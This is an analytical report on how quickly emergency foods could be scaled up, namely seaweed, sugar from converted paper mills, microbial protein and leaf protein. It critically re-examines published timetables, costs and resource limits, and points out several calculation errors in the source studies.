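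However, nutrients might be scarcer. Denkenberger notes that a lack of nutrients often limits seaweed growth today, and the extra ocean mixing that helps it in the nuclear winter simulations would not happen if the climate stayed the same. Industry might also damage the sea. The growth rates in Jehn and colleagues' model therefore can't simply carry over to this case, although the limits on building farms probably can.

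### How fast the industry has really grown

Seaweed production is growing far more slowly than the models require. The Fish Site, a trade publication, puts output at 35 million tonnes in 2019, and FAO estimates that the world produced 37.8 million tonnes of algae in 2022. *Africa faces fish supply challenge despite record global production, UN report warns* (The Eastleigh Voice, 2026) gives FAO's figure for 2024 as 40 million tonnes. These figures imply growth of about 2.7% a year from 2019 to 2024, compared with the 10% a year reported by The Fish Site.

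To supply 10% of calorie needs, farmers would have to produce about 2,500 million tonnes of fresh seaweed a year, more than 60 times the 2024 total. If production grew by 10% a year, this would take 43 years, and at 2.7% it would take about 155. In Jehn and colleagues' model, producers increase output by a much larger factor in about a year.

This comparison is a weak guide to what people could do in an emergency. Farmers expand only as fast as they can find buyers, and world seaweed exports fell by 4.4% in the first nine months of 2025. Famine would remove that constraint, and governments could waive slow permit procedures. Sahil Shah, who runs a British seaweed business, said in the same interview as Denkenberger that getting a farm into the water in the UK can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of pounds. The United States and Canada have just 248 permitted kelp farms after a decade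 of commercial growth, according to GreenWave's *2026 State of the Industry Report* (2026).

Some of the obstacles are physical, though, and wouldn't disappear in an emergency. SeaGrown's *transforming UK offshore marine algae biomass production* describes the British company's trials, in which strong currents and waves quickly broke longlines offshore. The company also found that young seaweed needed a long time in the hatchery and that putting out and bringing in the lines was inefficient. Hinge and colleagues' assumption that floating farms would work in water 100 metres deep rests partly on a simulation. Tropical seas may be calmer than British ones, but the trials are a reason to doubt that builders could use every site on the map. SeaGrown has since spent three years developing mechanised equipment and a way of seeding lines directly. The company says in its review of the year, *2025*,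 that it can now deploy offshore farms efficiently and repeatedly.

That project aimed for commercial growth and had no emergency deadline. In 2021 Denkenberger said he wanted pilot projects to show that people could scale up resilient foods quickly, but nobody appears to have published such a trial for seaweed by late 2026. The closest work concerns only the rope. In their preprint, Hinge and colleagues suggested using fabric from clothing if factories could not make enough synthetic rope. In *Seaweed Rope Testing*, Woods, Nauta and Pearce (2024) built a rig for 20 Canadian dollars to test the strength of denim strips. The widest strip, about 21 centimetres across, withstood a force equal to the weight of 168 kilograms. Denim may be strong enough for an emergency farm, but it would also have to last for months in salt water and waves.

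## Estimating how fast paper mills could be converted to make sugar

Makers of fibre sugar could start with factories that already cook wood and separate its fibres, whereas seaweed farmers would have to build most of what they needed from scratch. Throup and colleagues estimate that converted paper mills could deliver their first sugar about five months after a disaster and meet 28% of the world's calorie needs after about nine months. Their estimate already scales back the claim in Denkenberger and Pearce's 2014 book that fibre sugar could meet all of the world's needs within a year. The arithmetic behind the timetable is fairly sound, but the 28% is probably much too high.

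### How fibre becomes sugar

Dry plant matter is typically 40–50% cellulose, 25–30% hemicellulose and 15–20% lignin. Cellulose and hemicellulose are long chains of sugar molecules, which people can't digest until something breaks them up. Lignin, which stiffens the plant, contains no sugar. Throup and colleagues base their process on a design by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) for making ethanol from plant fibre, and stop at the point where the sugar is ready:

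1. Workers treat chipped wood or straw with acid and heat, which opens up the fibres and turns the hemicellulose into dissolved sugars.
2. They neutralise the acid.
3. They add cellulase, an enzyme that cuts cellulose into glucose. The plant makes this enzyme in its own tanks.
4. They filter out the lignin and concentrate the sugar. A boiler burns the lignin to make steam and electricity.

The product contains glucose, an ordinary food, but also xylose, which people digest only partly, and arabinose, which they can't digest. The mixture provides about 3.3 kilocalories per gram, compared with 4 for most carbohydrates. Throup and colleagues therefore count output in equivalent tonnes of ordinary carbohydrate, and the tonnages below use the same measure. Making one tonne, measured this way, takes about 2.8 tonnes of dry wood.

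ALLFED's *High tech solutions* describes the resulting sugars as safe to eat, but Throup and colleagues want food safety studies before anyone relies on them in an emergency, because the acid treatment can produce furfural, which is toxic. Producers also have little experience of making this kind of sugar as food. When the US Department of Energy asked about it in 2016, 21 companies and institutions replied. Eleven could make tonnes of it a day, but only one said its sugar was edible. Two companies, Renmatix and Comet Bio, have since developed edible versions. The average converted mill would have to make about 300 tonnes a day.

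### What a paper mill already has

Throup and colleagues estimated how much new equipment a mill would need by pricing each part of the NREL plant and checking which parts a typical kraft mill already has. (Kraft mills, a common type, make pulp by cooking wood chips in chemicals.) The whole plant needs $298 million of installed equipment. A kraft mill of similar size already has about 85% of this by cost. The remaining $46 million consists of $20 million for breaking down the cellulose, $13 million for making enzymes, $7 million for storing wood and $6 million for tanks. The largest savings come from the boiler, the cooking equipment and the wastewater plant.

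The average mill is only about a third of that size. Small plants cost more per tonne of output, so Throup and colleagues scale the cost by relative size to the power of 0.7:

$46 million × (20 ÷ 59)^0.7 = $22 million.

Round-the-clock construction raises this to $32 million. Piping, engineering, fees, a reserve for overruns and working capital bring the total to $57 million per mill.

Throup and colleagues made the same comparison for three other industries. Their accepted manuscript says that plants making ethanol from maize already have 62% of the equipment, but its cost table shows that they *lack* 62%. The published abstract corrects this to 37%. The figure for paper mills changed only from 85% to 84%. The table below combines the published percentages with the manuscript's costs and outputs.

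| | Sites | Equipment already there | Cost per site | Total cost | Share of calorie needs | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper mills | 4,257 | 84% | $57 million | $243 billion | 28% | 19 weeks |
| Sugarcane ethanol plants | 124 | 65% | $405 million | $50 billion | 4% | 25 weeks |
| Maize ethanol plants | 237 | 37% | $780 million | $185 billion | 9% | 28 weeks |
| Breweries | 12,018 | 39% | $108 million | $1,298 billion | 28% | 21 weeks |

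Together they could meet about 70% of needs, but Throup and colleagues expect this to take around four years. Paper mills would be converted first because each tonne of yearly output costs about $520 to add, compared with $2,700 at a brewery.

The comparison favors paper mills. It treats their cooking equipment as fully adequate, although Throup and colleagues think such equipment would probably need upgrading. Mills that use other pulping methods would get less sugar from the same wood. Mills that buy their pulp or recycle waste paper have no wood-cooking equipment to reuse.

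### The timetable

The estimate for a single mill has three stages:

| Stage | Length | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and design | 4 weeks | 1 month |
| Conversion, working round the clock | 19 weeks | 5.3 months |
| Start-up at half output | about 14 weeks | 8.6 months |

Converting a paper mill to make sugar would take 58 weeks at ordinary speed. The start-up period is a quarter of that, even if construction were faster, because engineers would still need time to fix faults.

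The 58-week estimate comes from data on British factories, which show that more expensive factories take longer to build. Cost explained only 30% of the variation in construction time at first, and 50% after Throup and colleagues removed some very small factories that had taken a long time and added the NREL plant. Paper mills are the cheapest conversions in the study, so errors among small projects affect their estimate most. The data also describe new factories, and a conversion could be quicker because the site is ready, or slower because workers have to fit new equipment around old.

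Allowing four weeks for design is a bolder assumption, since NREL expected design and organisation to take a year. If this stage took 12 weeks, the first sugar would arrive after seven months and full output after ten and a half. If it took a year, the first sugar would arrive after 16 months. Governments could avoid much of this delay by choosing sites and preparing detailed designs in advance, as Throup and colleagues recommend.

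### Round-the-clock construction

Crews that work in shifts through all 168 hours of the week can finish a project much sooner than a single crew working 40 hours. If they worked equally well at all hours, they would need 40 ÷ 168, or 24%, of the normal time. Throup and colleagues allow for lower productivity with a formula from research on shift work:

productivity loss = 0.22052 + 0.07152 × ln(share of work done by extra shifts).

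They put that share at 75%, which gives a loss of 20%. The accepted manuscript then multiplies:

24% × (1 − 20%) = 19%.

This can't be right, because it means that less productive crews would finish sooner. The loss should lengthen the job:

24% ÷ (1 − 20%) = 30%.

Throup and colleagues do divide in the matching formula for adding more workers to a site, by raising the bracket to the power of −1, so they probably left out the same exponent here. But the manuscript and the published abstract both give the result as 32%, so a missing exponent explains most of the discrepancy but not all of it. They may have reached 32% by starting from a quarter of the normal time, for four equal shifts, and applying the 22% loss that the formula gives when all the work is shift work, but this is a guess. The difference is small for a paper mill, since 30% of 58 weeks is about 17 weeks and 32% is about 19.

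The cost factor also uses the 32% figure. One shift at normal pay plus three at 120% of normal pay cost 4.6 times as much per week as one normal shift alone, and 4.6 × 32% = 1.47. Throup and colleagues apply this 47% increase to all capital costs, but labour usually accounts for less than half of those costs, so their estimate of the extra expense is probably too high.

However, applying the productivity formula to extra shifts that do 75% of the work takes it beyond the range of its data. Hanna, Chang and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of shift work on labor productivity for labor intensive contractor*, found effects ranging from an 11% gain to a 17% loss. In the formula, a 17% loss corresponds to extra shifts doing only about half of the work. Hanna (2004), in *Schedule Compression Effects on Labor Productivity*, studied sheet-metal contractors whose extra shifts did between 2% and 53% of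 the work, and he warned readers not to apply his results outside that range. He advised using a second shift only for small, well-defined jobs that need little engineering support. Night crews sleep less and make more mistakes, and most of their suppliers are closed. Suppliers could stay open in an emergency, but fitting a new chemical process into an old mill would still be a large, complex job.

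Even a much larger loss would not ruin the timetable. The conversion would take 23 weeks if shift work cut productivity by 40%, and 28 weeks if it cut productivity by half. A more serious problem is that the factor shortens the whole schedule, including any time spent waiting for tanks, filters and evaporators. Extra shifts would not make the equipment arrive sooner, and thousands of mills would be ordering it at once.

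Other ways to speed up construction looked worse. Workers on an 84-hour week are only 42% as productive by the tenth week, and doubling the number of workers on site would cut construction time by just 13% because they would get in one another's way. Assembling prefabricated modules could save 20–50% of the time, but the factories that make them would first have to expand.

### Enough mills, money and wood

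The 28% comes from multiplying the number of mills by the output of each:

4,257 × 0.11 million tonnes = 468 million tonnes a year,

which is 28% of the 1,700 million tonnes that would feed everyone. At half output the mills would meet about 14% of needs. People now get 11% of their calories from sugar, which is why Throup and colleagues say the mills could satisfy current sugar demand after five months. Both results require builders to convert essentially every paper mill in the world at the same time.

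The money might be available. Converting all the mills would cost $243 billion, about half of the $489 billion a year that Throup and colleagues allow. That budget is what the chemical, power, paper, brewing and related industries normally spend on new plant and equipment, and it stands for the skilled workers and machinery that governments could redirect. But a yearly budget can't all go into the first 19 weeks. García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Methane Single Cell Protein*, use the same budget for another food and divide it between successive waves of construction. By that rule the first wave of mills would get

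$489 billion × 19 ÷ 52 = $179 billion,

enough for about 3,100 mills. They could meet 20% of needs after nine months, and the rest would reach full output only after about 13. All the mills would fit into the first wave if the budget had to cover only the $32 million of equipment at each one.

Throup and colleagues point out that all manufacturers invest about $2,700 billion a year, so governments could find more money if other industries retrained their workers. But estimates that each use the full $489 billion can't be added together, because a welder can't convert a paper mill and build a protein factory at the same time.

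Wood supply is a harder limit. Feeding everyone would take 4.7 billion tonnes of dry wood a year, and loggers remove about one billion, so all the wood now felled would meet only 21% of food needs. Meeting 28% would take 1.3 billion tonnes, about 30% more than the world now fells for all purposes, including fuel and building. Throup and colleagues give the 21% figure correctly in their appendix, but the manuscript's main text reverses it, saying that feeding everyone would take about 21% of the trees felled each year.

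Crop residues such as straw amount to another 3.5 billion tonnes a year, but they would disappear along with the harvests. Living plants contain far more, about 900 billion tonnes of dry matter. To use it, people would have to expand logging, chipping and transport as quickly as they converted the mills. Throup and colleagues expect this machinery to need only about 1% of the world's liquid fuel, even to feed everyone, but they leave supply chains out of their timetable.

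The assumed capacity of the mills is also implausibly high. Throup and colleagues estimated the number of mills worldwide from Europe, which has 891 mills and about a fifth of the world market, and assumed that each mill produces 234,300 tonnes of pulp a year. The resulting 4,257 mills would make almost a billion tonnes of pulp a year, as much as the dry weight of all the wood that loggers remove. Yet much of that wood becomes fuel or timber, and pulping removes lignin from the rest. Either the number of mills or their average size must be far too high, perhaps because the count includes mills that don't make their own pulp.

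Suppose that half of all felled wood went to pulp mills and that half of its weight became pulp. Real capacity would then be a quarter of what was assumed, and the converted mills would meet about 7% of calorie needs instead of 28%. The first sugar would still arrive just as soon.

### How much sugar people could eat

The US Institute of Medicine advises people to get no more than 25% of their energy from added sugar. Someone at that limit would eat about 160 grams of the dried mixture a day. The limit exists to keep diets balanced, and going over it for a few months would be better than starving. But sugar contains no protein, fat or vitamins, so people would also need other foods. Factories could use some of the sugar to grow protein-rich fungi. *Global potential of integrated biorefineries for leaf protein and sugar* models factories that would make both protein and sugar from crops such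 as alfalfa.

Throup and colleagues expect sugar from paper mills to cost $0.82 a kilogram in shops, or about $0.43 for a day's calories. They get the shop price by doubling the production cost. When they raised or lowered capital costs by 50%, production still reached the 25% limit within about a year.

The sugar would help little after a sudden, total loss of harvests. Six months of reserves would be nearly gone when the mills started, and sugar that met 14% of needs would extend them by only three or four days. If farmers still produced half of what people needed, the same reserves would last 12 months without sugar, about 13 months if sugar reached 7% of needs, and about 17 months if it reached 25%.

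### Wartime and pandemic conversions

Throup and colleagues defend their timetable with examples of factories that switched products quickly. In October 1940 a US defence official asked carmakers to produce aircraft parts worth $9.2 billion in 2020 dollars. Five months later, one division of General Motors was making 350 aircraft engines a month, although the United States had not yet entered the war. The carmakers' military output then grew from $11.7 billion in January 1942 to $28.2 billion in July, doubling about every five months.

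Training was quick as well. In 1918, American women new to factory work trained for five or six months and then produced three-quarters as much as the skilled workers they had replaced. People could learn basic welding in 30 days, though becoming an expert took far longer.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, perfume makers switched to making hand sanitiser and electronics companies to making ventilators. For the most complex products, manufacturers needed four to 12 weeks before they could expand production. Throup and colleagues use the low end of that range, four weeks, as their estimate for design.

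These examples show that governments and companies can reorganise quickly when they have a clear goal and a guaranteed buyer. They are weaker evidence that paper mills could be converted quickly. The wartime figures come from a history published by the carmakers' own association, and Throup and colleagues don't say whether the General Motors division had made aircraft engines before. A perfume factory that switches to hand sanitiser already handles alcohol and bottles. Hand sanitiser and ventilators were also established products, whereas nobody appears to have converted a paper mill to make edible sugar, even as a trial. Throup and colleagues therefore call for pilot conversions. Even one would show whether 19 weeks is realistic and how much of the old equipment works for making sugar.

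### The slow growth of cellulosic ethanol

The closest peacetime comparison is cellulosic ethanol, a fuel made by fermenting sugar from plant fibre. Making it requires nearly all the equipment of a fibre sugar plant, so the industry's record shows how hard the process is to expand. An official US projection from 2012 was for about 40 billion litres of such fuels in 2020. Throup and colleagues put the world's actual capacity that year at around 1.4 billion litres, or 3.5% of the projection. No comparable world total appears to have been published for 2026.

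The whole industry's 2020 capacity was equivalent to about six NREL plants, each able to make 231 million litres of ethanol or 0.33 million tonnes of sugar a year. Together, they could have supplied roughly 0.1% of the world's calorie needs. The paper mills in Throup and colleagues' estimate would have to produce more than 200 times as much sugar within nine months.

Part of the reason is that investors had little to gain from an unfamiliar process with thin margins. The NREL plant would make sugar for about $0.43 a kilogram in normal times, while ordinary sugar sold for $0.22–0.50 in the five years to 2021. Hart, in *Pulp and paper mills*, thinks paper companies are most likely to enter the business by buying a small plant that already works, rather than paying for the first of its kind. In a famine, governments could pay for the first plants and buy everything they made.

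Technical problems would remain. The lignin residue varies in size and is hard to separate from water, and food production needs cleaner equipment than fuel production. Throup and colleagues assume that engineers have already solved these problems, and that each mill needs only 14 weeks at half output to deal with its own faults. If the mills shared a flawed design, engineers might discover the flaw in thousands of them at once. Converting a few mills first would reduce this risk but add several months.

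### Converting mills without a nuclear winter

During automated industrial expansion, mill owners could spread their costs over more years. Throup and colleagues estimate that sugar from a new plant would cost $0.52 a kilogram to produce if costs were spread over 30 years, compared with $0.87 if they were spread over six years and the plant was built around the clock. Mills could also burn lignin to generate some of their own electricity, which would help if other users had taken most of the supply.

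Automation might speed up the conversion. Machines that worked as well at night as during the day would need only 24% of the normal construction time, or about 14 weeks per mill, and the first sugar would arrive after four months. The wood supply could rise or fall. Forests would keep growing in full sunlight, and companies that cleared them for industry would produce large amounts of wood for a time. But once factories or solar panels covered the land, no new trees would grow there, and the mills would have to run on stored wood.

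## Estimating how fast protein from microbes and leaves could be scaled up

Single-cell protein and leaf protein concentrate could supply the protein that sugar from paper mills lacks. Factories for either could deliver their first food after seven or eight months. Published estimates of the time needed to meet the whole world's protein needs range from one or two years for leaf protein to as many as ten for microbes fed on hydrogen.

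### From gas to powder

Some bacteria, such as *Methylococcus capsulatus*, live on methane, the main component of natural gas. García Martínez and colleagues describe how a factory would turn them into food:

1. Operators feed natural gas, oxygen, ammonia and small amounts of minerals into a tank of water and bacteria. The bacteria get energy and carbon from the methane, and nitrogen for protein from the ammonia.
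2. The bacteria multiply continuously, and operators keep drawing off the broth, which is only 1–3% bacteria by weight.
3. Heating the broth to 60–70°C activates enzymes that break down the bacteria's nucleic acids (DNA and RNA), which then leak into the water.
4. Centrifuges remove most of the water, a machine breaks open the cells to make them easier to digest, and a dryer turns the paste into powder.

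The overall reaction in the tank is roughly

CH₄ + 1.453 O₂ + 0.104 NH₃ → 0.521 biomass + 0.479 CO₂ + 1.687 H₂O.

About half of the methane's carbon ends up in the bacteria, and each kilogram of methane yields 0.8 kilograms of dry powder. The powder is 50–80% protein and contains more energy per gram than sugar because it includes some fat. Including the energy in the methane, a factory uses 31–42 kilowatt-hours to make a kilogram of powder, which contains about six kilowatt-hours. Drying alone takes nearly six kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

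Nucleic acids make up 8–12% of the untreated bacteria, and too much of them can cause gout and kidney stones. An adult can safely eat about four grams of nucleic acids a day, the amount in 44 grams of untreated powder. That much powder could supply up to 59% of a day's protein. In an emergency, people could therefore eat some of the powder that companies now make for animals, even before engineers added the heating step. But when García Martínez and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had published a study of how well people absorb protein from these bacteria. The closest evidence came from fish, which digested the protein well.

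### Rebuilding the methane timetable

The estimate is based on a plant proposed by the company Unibio. The plant would make about 100,800 tonnes of food-grade powder a year. With its own oxygen supply, it would cost $329 million, or $481 million with round-the-clock construction. After four weeks of design, construction would take 87 weeks at ordinary speed or 27 weeks around the clock. The plant would then run at half output for about 22 weeks.

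García Martínez and colleagues use the same $489 billion yearly budget as the paper mill estimate. Each 27-week wave of construction would get

$489 billion × 27 ÷ 52 = $254 billion,

enough for about 530 plants with a combined output of 53 million tonnes a year. The table follows successive waves, assuming that the powder is 65% protein, that people need 60 grams of protein a day, and that they waste 12% of the food.

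| Months after the decision | Plants in operation | Share of calorie needs | Share of protein needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | First wave at half output | 2% | 9% |
| 12 | First wave at full output | 4% | 18% |
| 13 | Second wave starts | 6% | 27% |
| 18 | Second wave at full output | 8% | 36% |
| 20 | Third wave starts | 10% | 45% |

This matches the published result that the plants would meet about 2% of calorie needs and 7–11% of protein needs at the end of the first year. However, the first wave would reach full output about a week later. Output would double in that week and triple within six weeks, so the one-year figures understate how fast methane protein could be scaled up. García Martínez and colleagues expect methane protein to meet all of the world's protein needs after 2.5 to 4.5 years, with a best estimate of 3.5.

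They don't recommend building more plants than that, because other foods could supply calories sooner. Denkenberger and Pearce once suggested that methane-fed bacteria could provide all of humanity's calories within about six months. The 2022 study's estimate is ten years. Even that is hard to reconcile with round-the-clock construction, which would cost $6.1 trillion, or 12.5 years of the budget. Building at ordinary speed would cost $4.1 trillion, which fits the ten-year estimate better. It would deliver the first food much later but eventually produce more than round-the-clock construction, because each dollar pays for more capacity.

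The speed of scale-up depends heavily on the budget. The world spends about $12 trillion a year on construction of all kinds. If governments could redirect all of it, one round of new factories could feed everyone in just over a year. But most of that money pays for homes, offices and roads, and the firms that build them don't make fermentation tanks or centrifuges.

Raw materials are less of a problem. Meeting the world's protein needs would take 13–25% of its natural gas, 5–8% of its electricity and 26% of its ammonia. Oil and gas companies burn off or vent about 150 billion cubic metres of gas a year and pump another 450 billion back underground. That gas could supply 56–100% of the methane needed, though the burned and vented gas alone would cover only 14–29%. The ammonia would come from fertiliser factories, which would have plenty to spare if farming had stopped, but farmers would still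 need much of it if harvests declined gradually.

Allowing four weeks for design is as optimistic here as it is for paper mills. If design took a year, the first powder would arrive after 18 months instead of seven.

In shops, the powder would cost $3–5 a kilogram, or about 28–48 cents for a day's protein. This assumes that a plant has to pay for itself in six years. With ordinary construction and a normal 20-year life, the price would fall to about $1.50–3.70 a kilogram.

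### Why converted mills would be faster

A methane protein plant would be built on an empty site, while a converted mill would already have most of the equipment it needed. The new plant would also cost several times as much, so the model estimates 27 weeks for it and 19 for the converted mill.

Those eight weeks matter less than the cost of building the plants. Methane protein plants cost about $4,800 per tonne of yearly output, while converted paper mills cost about $520. Even after allowing for the protein powder's higher energy content, the mills would produce about seven times as many calories for the same money. Most of the delay comes from waiting for later waves of construction, because the budget is too small to build enough plants at once.

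García Martínez and colleagues looked for factories that could be converted to make methane protein. Whey protein factories already have centrifuges and dryers, but they make only about 1% of the tonnage required. By the study's figures, cheese powder and fertiliser factories together appear to have enough capacity, and reusing their dryers, buildings and utilities might save 40% of the cost. But the capacity given for cheese powder factories, 93 million tonnes a year, must be wrong, because it is several times the world's entire output of cheese. Fertiliser factories would also be needed to make ammonia, and the researchers doubt that existing dryers and centrifuges would suit the process.

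García Martínez and colleagues also considered production at home, but they consider large factories more realistic. People could let the bacteria settle in trays in a refrigerator and then boil the sludge, without a centrifuge or a dryer. But mixtures of methane and oxygen can explode, and each household would need a supply of the right bacteria and minerals.

### Using hydrogen instead of methane

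Other bacteria get their energy from hydrogen and their carbon from carbon dioxide. In *Potential of microbial protein from hydrogen for preventing mass starvation* (2021), García Martínez, Egbejimba and colleagues estimated how fast factories could produce food from these bacteria. Operators could make the hydrogen by splitting water with electricity (electrolysis) or by reacting coal with oxygen and steam (gasification). They would then grow and dry the bacteria much as they would bacteria fed on methane.

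Plants that grow bacteria on hydrogen are more expensive because of the hydrogen equipment. With round-the-clock construction, a plant of the same size would cost $563 million to $1.24 billion. The low end assumes electrolysis and free carbon dioxide from a nearby factory, so none has to be captured from the air. With the usual budget, hydrogen-fed bacteria could meet 1–2% of calorie needs and 3–10% of protein needs after one year, and all protein needs after three to ten years.

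García Martínez and colleagues name platinum, which electrolysis equipment often contains, as a severe limit. They calculate that feeding everyone this way would take nearly 600,000 tonnes of it, almost nine times the world's reserves. Their own inputs give a much smaller amount. They assume $8 of platinum per kilowatt at a price of $1,500 per troy ounce, which is about 0.17 grams. Making enough hydrogen to feed everyone would take about 3.5 billion kilowatts, so the total is

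3.5 billion × 0.17 grams ≈ 600 tonnes.

That is a thousandth of the published figure and about three years of mining, so the published figure was probably meant to be in kilograms, not tonnes. Producing only the world's protein would take less than one year's platinum output.

Electricity is a more serious limit on electrolysis. Meeting the world's protein needs this way would take 30–48% of the electricity the world used at the time of the study. Gasification needs far less electricity, but it would require 2,400–3,900 new gasifiers, when the world had about 700. Both methods also need magnesium, as do methane-fed bacteria. If the bacteria need as much magnesium as the finished powder contains, meeting the world's protein needs would take roughly 70–110% of the world's production of suitable magnesium salt, although they might need less.

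The study rules out solar power because it assumes a darkened sky. During automated industrial expansion, solar panels might be among the first things the machines built, and hydrogen-fed bacteria could turn some of that electricity into food without using farmland. But whoever owned that electricity would have to give it up, and only about a sixth of the energy would end up in the food if the factory captured its carbon dioxide from the air.

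### What companies have built

*Microbes*, a 2021 review, says that producers made protein from methane on an industrial scale in the 1970s and tested it successfully on cattle, pigs and chickens. Imperial Chemical Industries made Pruteen, the first microbial protein on the market, from bacteria fed on methanol in a 1,500-cubic-metre tank. Interest later declined, and new companies have had to rebuild the industry.

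Their experience so far does little to test the 27-week estimate. The hydrogen study reported that Unibio and another company, Calysta, were each building a plant to make about 100,000 tonnes of methane protein a year. The *Microbes* review, from the same year, put Calysta's production in Teesside, England, at "several tonnes". A year later, García Martínez and colleagues still had no data from a full-scale commercial plant. They wrote that a commercial plant typically makes 10,000–20,000 tonnes a year, a tenth to a fifth of the output of the plant in their model. In the model, builders finish about 530 plants of that larger size in the first seven months.

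Neither study gives construction start and finish dates for an actual methane protein plant. The 87-week estimate, like the one for paper mills, comes from data on other kinds of factories, and the 27-week figure relies on an assumption about the effect of shift work. Unibio's cost estimate was also for a plant it had not yet built.

Even complete records would need careful interpretation, because a company's plans can slip for reasons other than construction:

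- **Finance.** Investors want to know that the product will sell. *Advancements in the production of value-added products via methane biotransformation by methanotrophs* reports that it goes mainly into fish feed, where it has to compete with cheap alternatives such as soybean meal.
- **Approval.** Calysta and Unibio have shown interest in selling protein for people, but feed was their main business in 2022. By then Solar Foods, a Finnish company that uses hydrogen-fed bacteria, had applied for permission to sell its product as human food.
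- **Construction.** Builders have to obtain and install tanks, compressors, centrifuges and dryers, then find out why the new plant doesn't work as designed.

In a famine, governments could quickly arrange finance and grant approvals, but they could do much less to speed up construction or fix the shortage of people who have run such a plant.

Each full-size plant that already existed could meet the protein needs of about 2.6 million people, or the full calorie needs of 620,000. Its operators could also train others, and engineers could copy its proven design.

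### Pressing protein out of leaves

Leaf protein needs no gas, and the chemistry is much simpler than for microbial protein. The idea dates back to the early twentieth century, according to *Coupling the benefits of grassland crops and green biorefining* (Jørgensen et al., 2022). Farmers mow a crop such as alfalfa and leave the roots to grow back. Machines crush and press the plants to separate a green juice from the fibre. Heating the juice to about 85°C makes the protein clump together, so workers can separate it from the liquid and dry it. Protein breaks down in cut leaves, so factories have to be close to the fields and process each load quickly.

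The result is a green powder with a bitter, grassy taste. Producers can refine the juice further into nearly tasteless rubisco, the main protein in leaves, but this takes more equipment. In Protein Production Technology's *The resilience revolution* (2026), García Martínez says producers in Denmark and France have made about 7,000 tonnes of green protein a year, at least for animal feed. This shows that the machinery works, but even if the powder were pure protein, that output would be only 0.004% of what eight billion people need in a year. In September 2026, Project Drawdown's *Deploy Leaf Protein Concentrates* described the technology as "not ready at scale".

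*Global potential of integrated biorefineries for leaf protein and sugar*, published in March 2026, estimates how quickly production could be scaled up. The factories press protein out of leaves and can then turn the leftover fibre into sugar, or feed that sugar to microbes to make more protein. García Martínez and his co-authors calculate that factories making leaf protein and sugar could meet about 5% of the world's calorie needs in one year. Building only leaf protein factories could meet all of the world's protein needs within two years.

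In a trade magazine that August, García Martínez and Ross Milne gave construction times for a combined plant of 86–90 weeks at ordinary speed and 28–29 weeks with round-the-clock construction. Milne runs the leaf protein company Leaft Foods, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. These times are slightly longer than for a methane protein plant, so leaf protein's advantage probably comes from cheaper factories, which would let builders finish more of them at once. Converting paper mills could also reduce the cost of the sugar equipment.

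Leaf protein costs $0.67–1.83 a kilogram to make, less than methane protein. With sugar included, a day's calories would cost about $1–2 in shops. But leaf protein factories depend on the weather, so they are more vulnerable than factories that feed microbes on gas, as Milne and García Martínez acknowledge.

### Growing enough leaves

Leaf protein factories need a steady supply of leaves. According to the March 2026 study, grasslands could meet the world's protein needs even in an extreme nuclear winter, but only if farmers grew several times as much alfalfa, clover and other legumes. The two-year estimate is for building the factories, and legume production would have to grow just as fast.

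Aarhus University researchers found that factories could extract a larger share of the protein from alfalfa and red clover than from grass. These legumes also take nitrogen from the air, so they don't need nitrogen fertiliser, and farmers can cut them several times a year without resowing. But before the first cut, farmers have to obtain seed, sow it and wait for the plants to establish. Seed could run short in the first season because seed companies currently supply a much smaller crop.

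Land would be sufficient in a normal climate. Milne and García Martínez report that the world's pastures could produce about 22 billion tonnes of dry legumes a year with good management. Suppose that the plants are 16% protein and that factories recover half of it. Eight billion people need 175 million tonnes of protein a year, so farmers would have to harvest

175 million ÷ (0.16 × 0.5) ≈ 2,200 million tonnes,

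or a tenth of that potential. The remaining problem is to turn pasture into legume fields, and to mow and haul the crop, within two years.

Automated industrial expansion would shrink the area available for farming but might leave the climate suitable for a while. Yield per hectare would then matter more than total potential. Alfalfa can supply up to four tonnes of protein per hectare each year on well-managed land if microbes convert the leftover fibre, compared with about two tonnes for a record soybean crop. At four tonnes, 44 million hectares, or roughly 3% of the world's cropland, could meet the world's protein needs. Few farmers would reach that yield, but even a quarter of it would require only about 12% of cropland.

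Protecting a small area for leaf protein would not solve the calorie problem. García Martínez told Protein Production Technology that staple crops are still a more efficient source of food on most existing cropland. Leaf protein makes the most sense on grassland, where he says it yields more than ten times as much food as grazed beef. If industry took the pastures first, farmers would have to choose between alfalfa and grain on the remaining fields.

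Denkenberger hopes to avoid some of this competition by using leaves from food crops. The University of Canterbury's *Could leaves help feed humanity after disaster?* (2026) gives the example of a wheat field that provides both grain and leaf protein. But wheat leaves are mostly yellow by the time the grain is ripe, and cutting them earlier would reduce the grain harvest. García Martínez considers wheat leaves a less obvious first choice than alfalfa.

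### Village presses

People can also make leaf protein without a factory. The Institute of Food Technologists describes a charity, Kesho Congo, that gives malnourished children a food paste based on cowpea leaf protein. Such pastes usually rely on grains, milk powder, and beans or oilseeds. Aid workers normally provide them for two or three months, mostly to children under five, so each child needs only a modest amount.

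Feeding whole communities this way would take much more work. If fresh leaves are 80% water and the other assumptions above hold, supplying one adult's daily protein takes 3.75 kilograms of leaves. A village of 1,000 people would have to cut, carry, crush and press nearly four tonnes every day, then heat the juice and dry the product. Hand presses would probably recover less protein than factory machines, so the village would need even more leaves. Powered shredders and presses would save a lot of labour if the village had fuel or electricity.

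Small presses could still start sooner than factories because they need no large site or complex design, and local workshops could make many of the parts. Nobody appears to have published a ramp-up time for them, so any comparison with the 28 weeks for a factory is guesswork. They are best suited to supplementing the diets of children and others who need protein most, at least until factories open.

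Villages would also have crop residues as long as farmers still grew crops. *Quantifying alternative food potential of agricultural residue in rural communities* estimates that food made from residues in Nigeria could feed between 3.9 and 18.1 million people a year, covering 10–48% of the country's food deficit. The range reflects pessimistic and optimistic assumptions about how many edible calories people could extract. If harvests collapsed, there would be fewer residues just as people came to depend on them.

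### Toxins and dying leaves

Not all leaves are safe to eat, and concentrating their protein may also concentrate harmful substances. In *Toxic analysis of leaf protein concentrate regarding common agricultural residues*, researchers tested leaf protein from common crop residues. In some samples, every compound they found was either already approved by regulators or known to occur in common drinks. In others they found toxins but didn't measure the amounts, so the risk to people remained unknown. They call for much more screening, because the results could change with how the leaves are harvested, handled and stored.

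This uncertainty matters most for the proposed stopgap of collecting leaves that a disaster has killed or is about to kill. A sudden nuclear winter would leave huge quantities of dying green plants, and people could press food from them while they waited for other sources. But the leaves would begin to rot and lose protein long before the first new factories opened, so only people who already had presses could use much of the supply. Many of the leaves would also come from wild plants and trees that nobody had tested.

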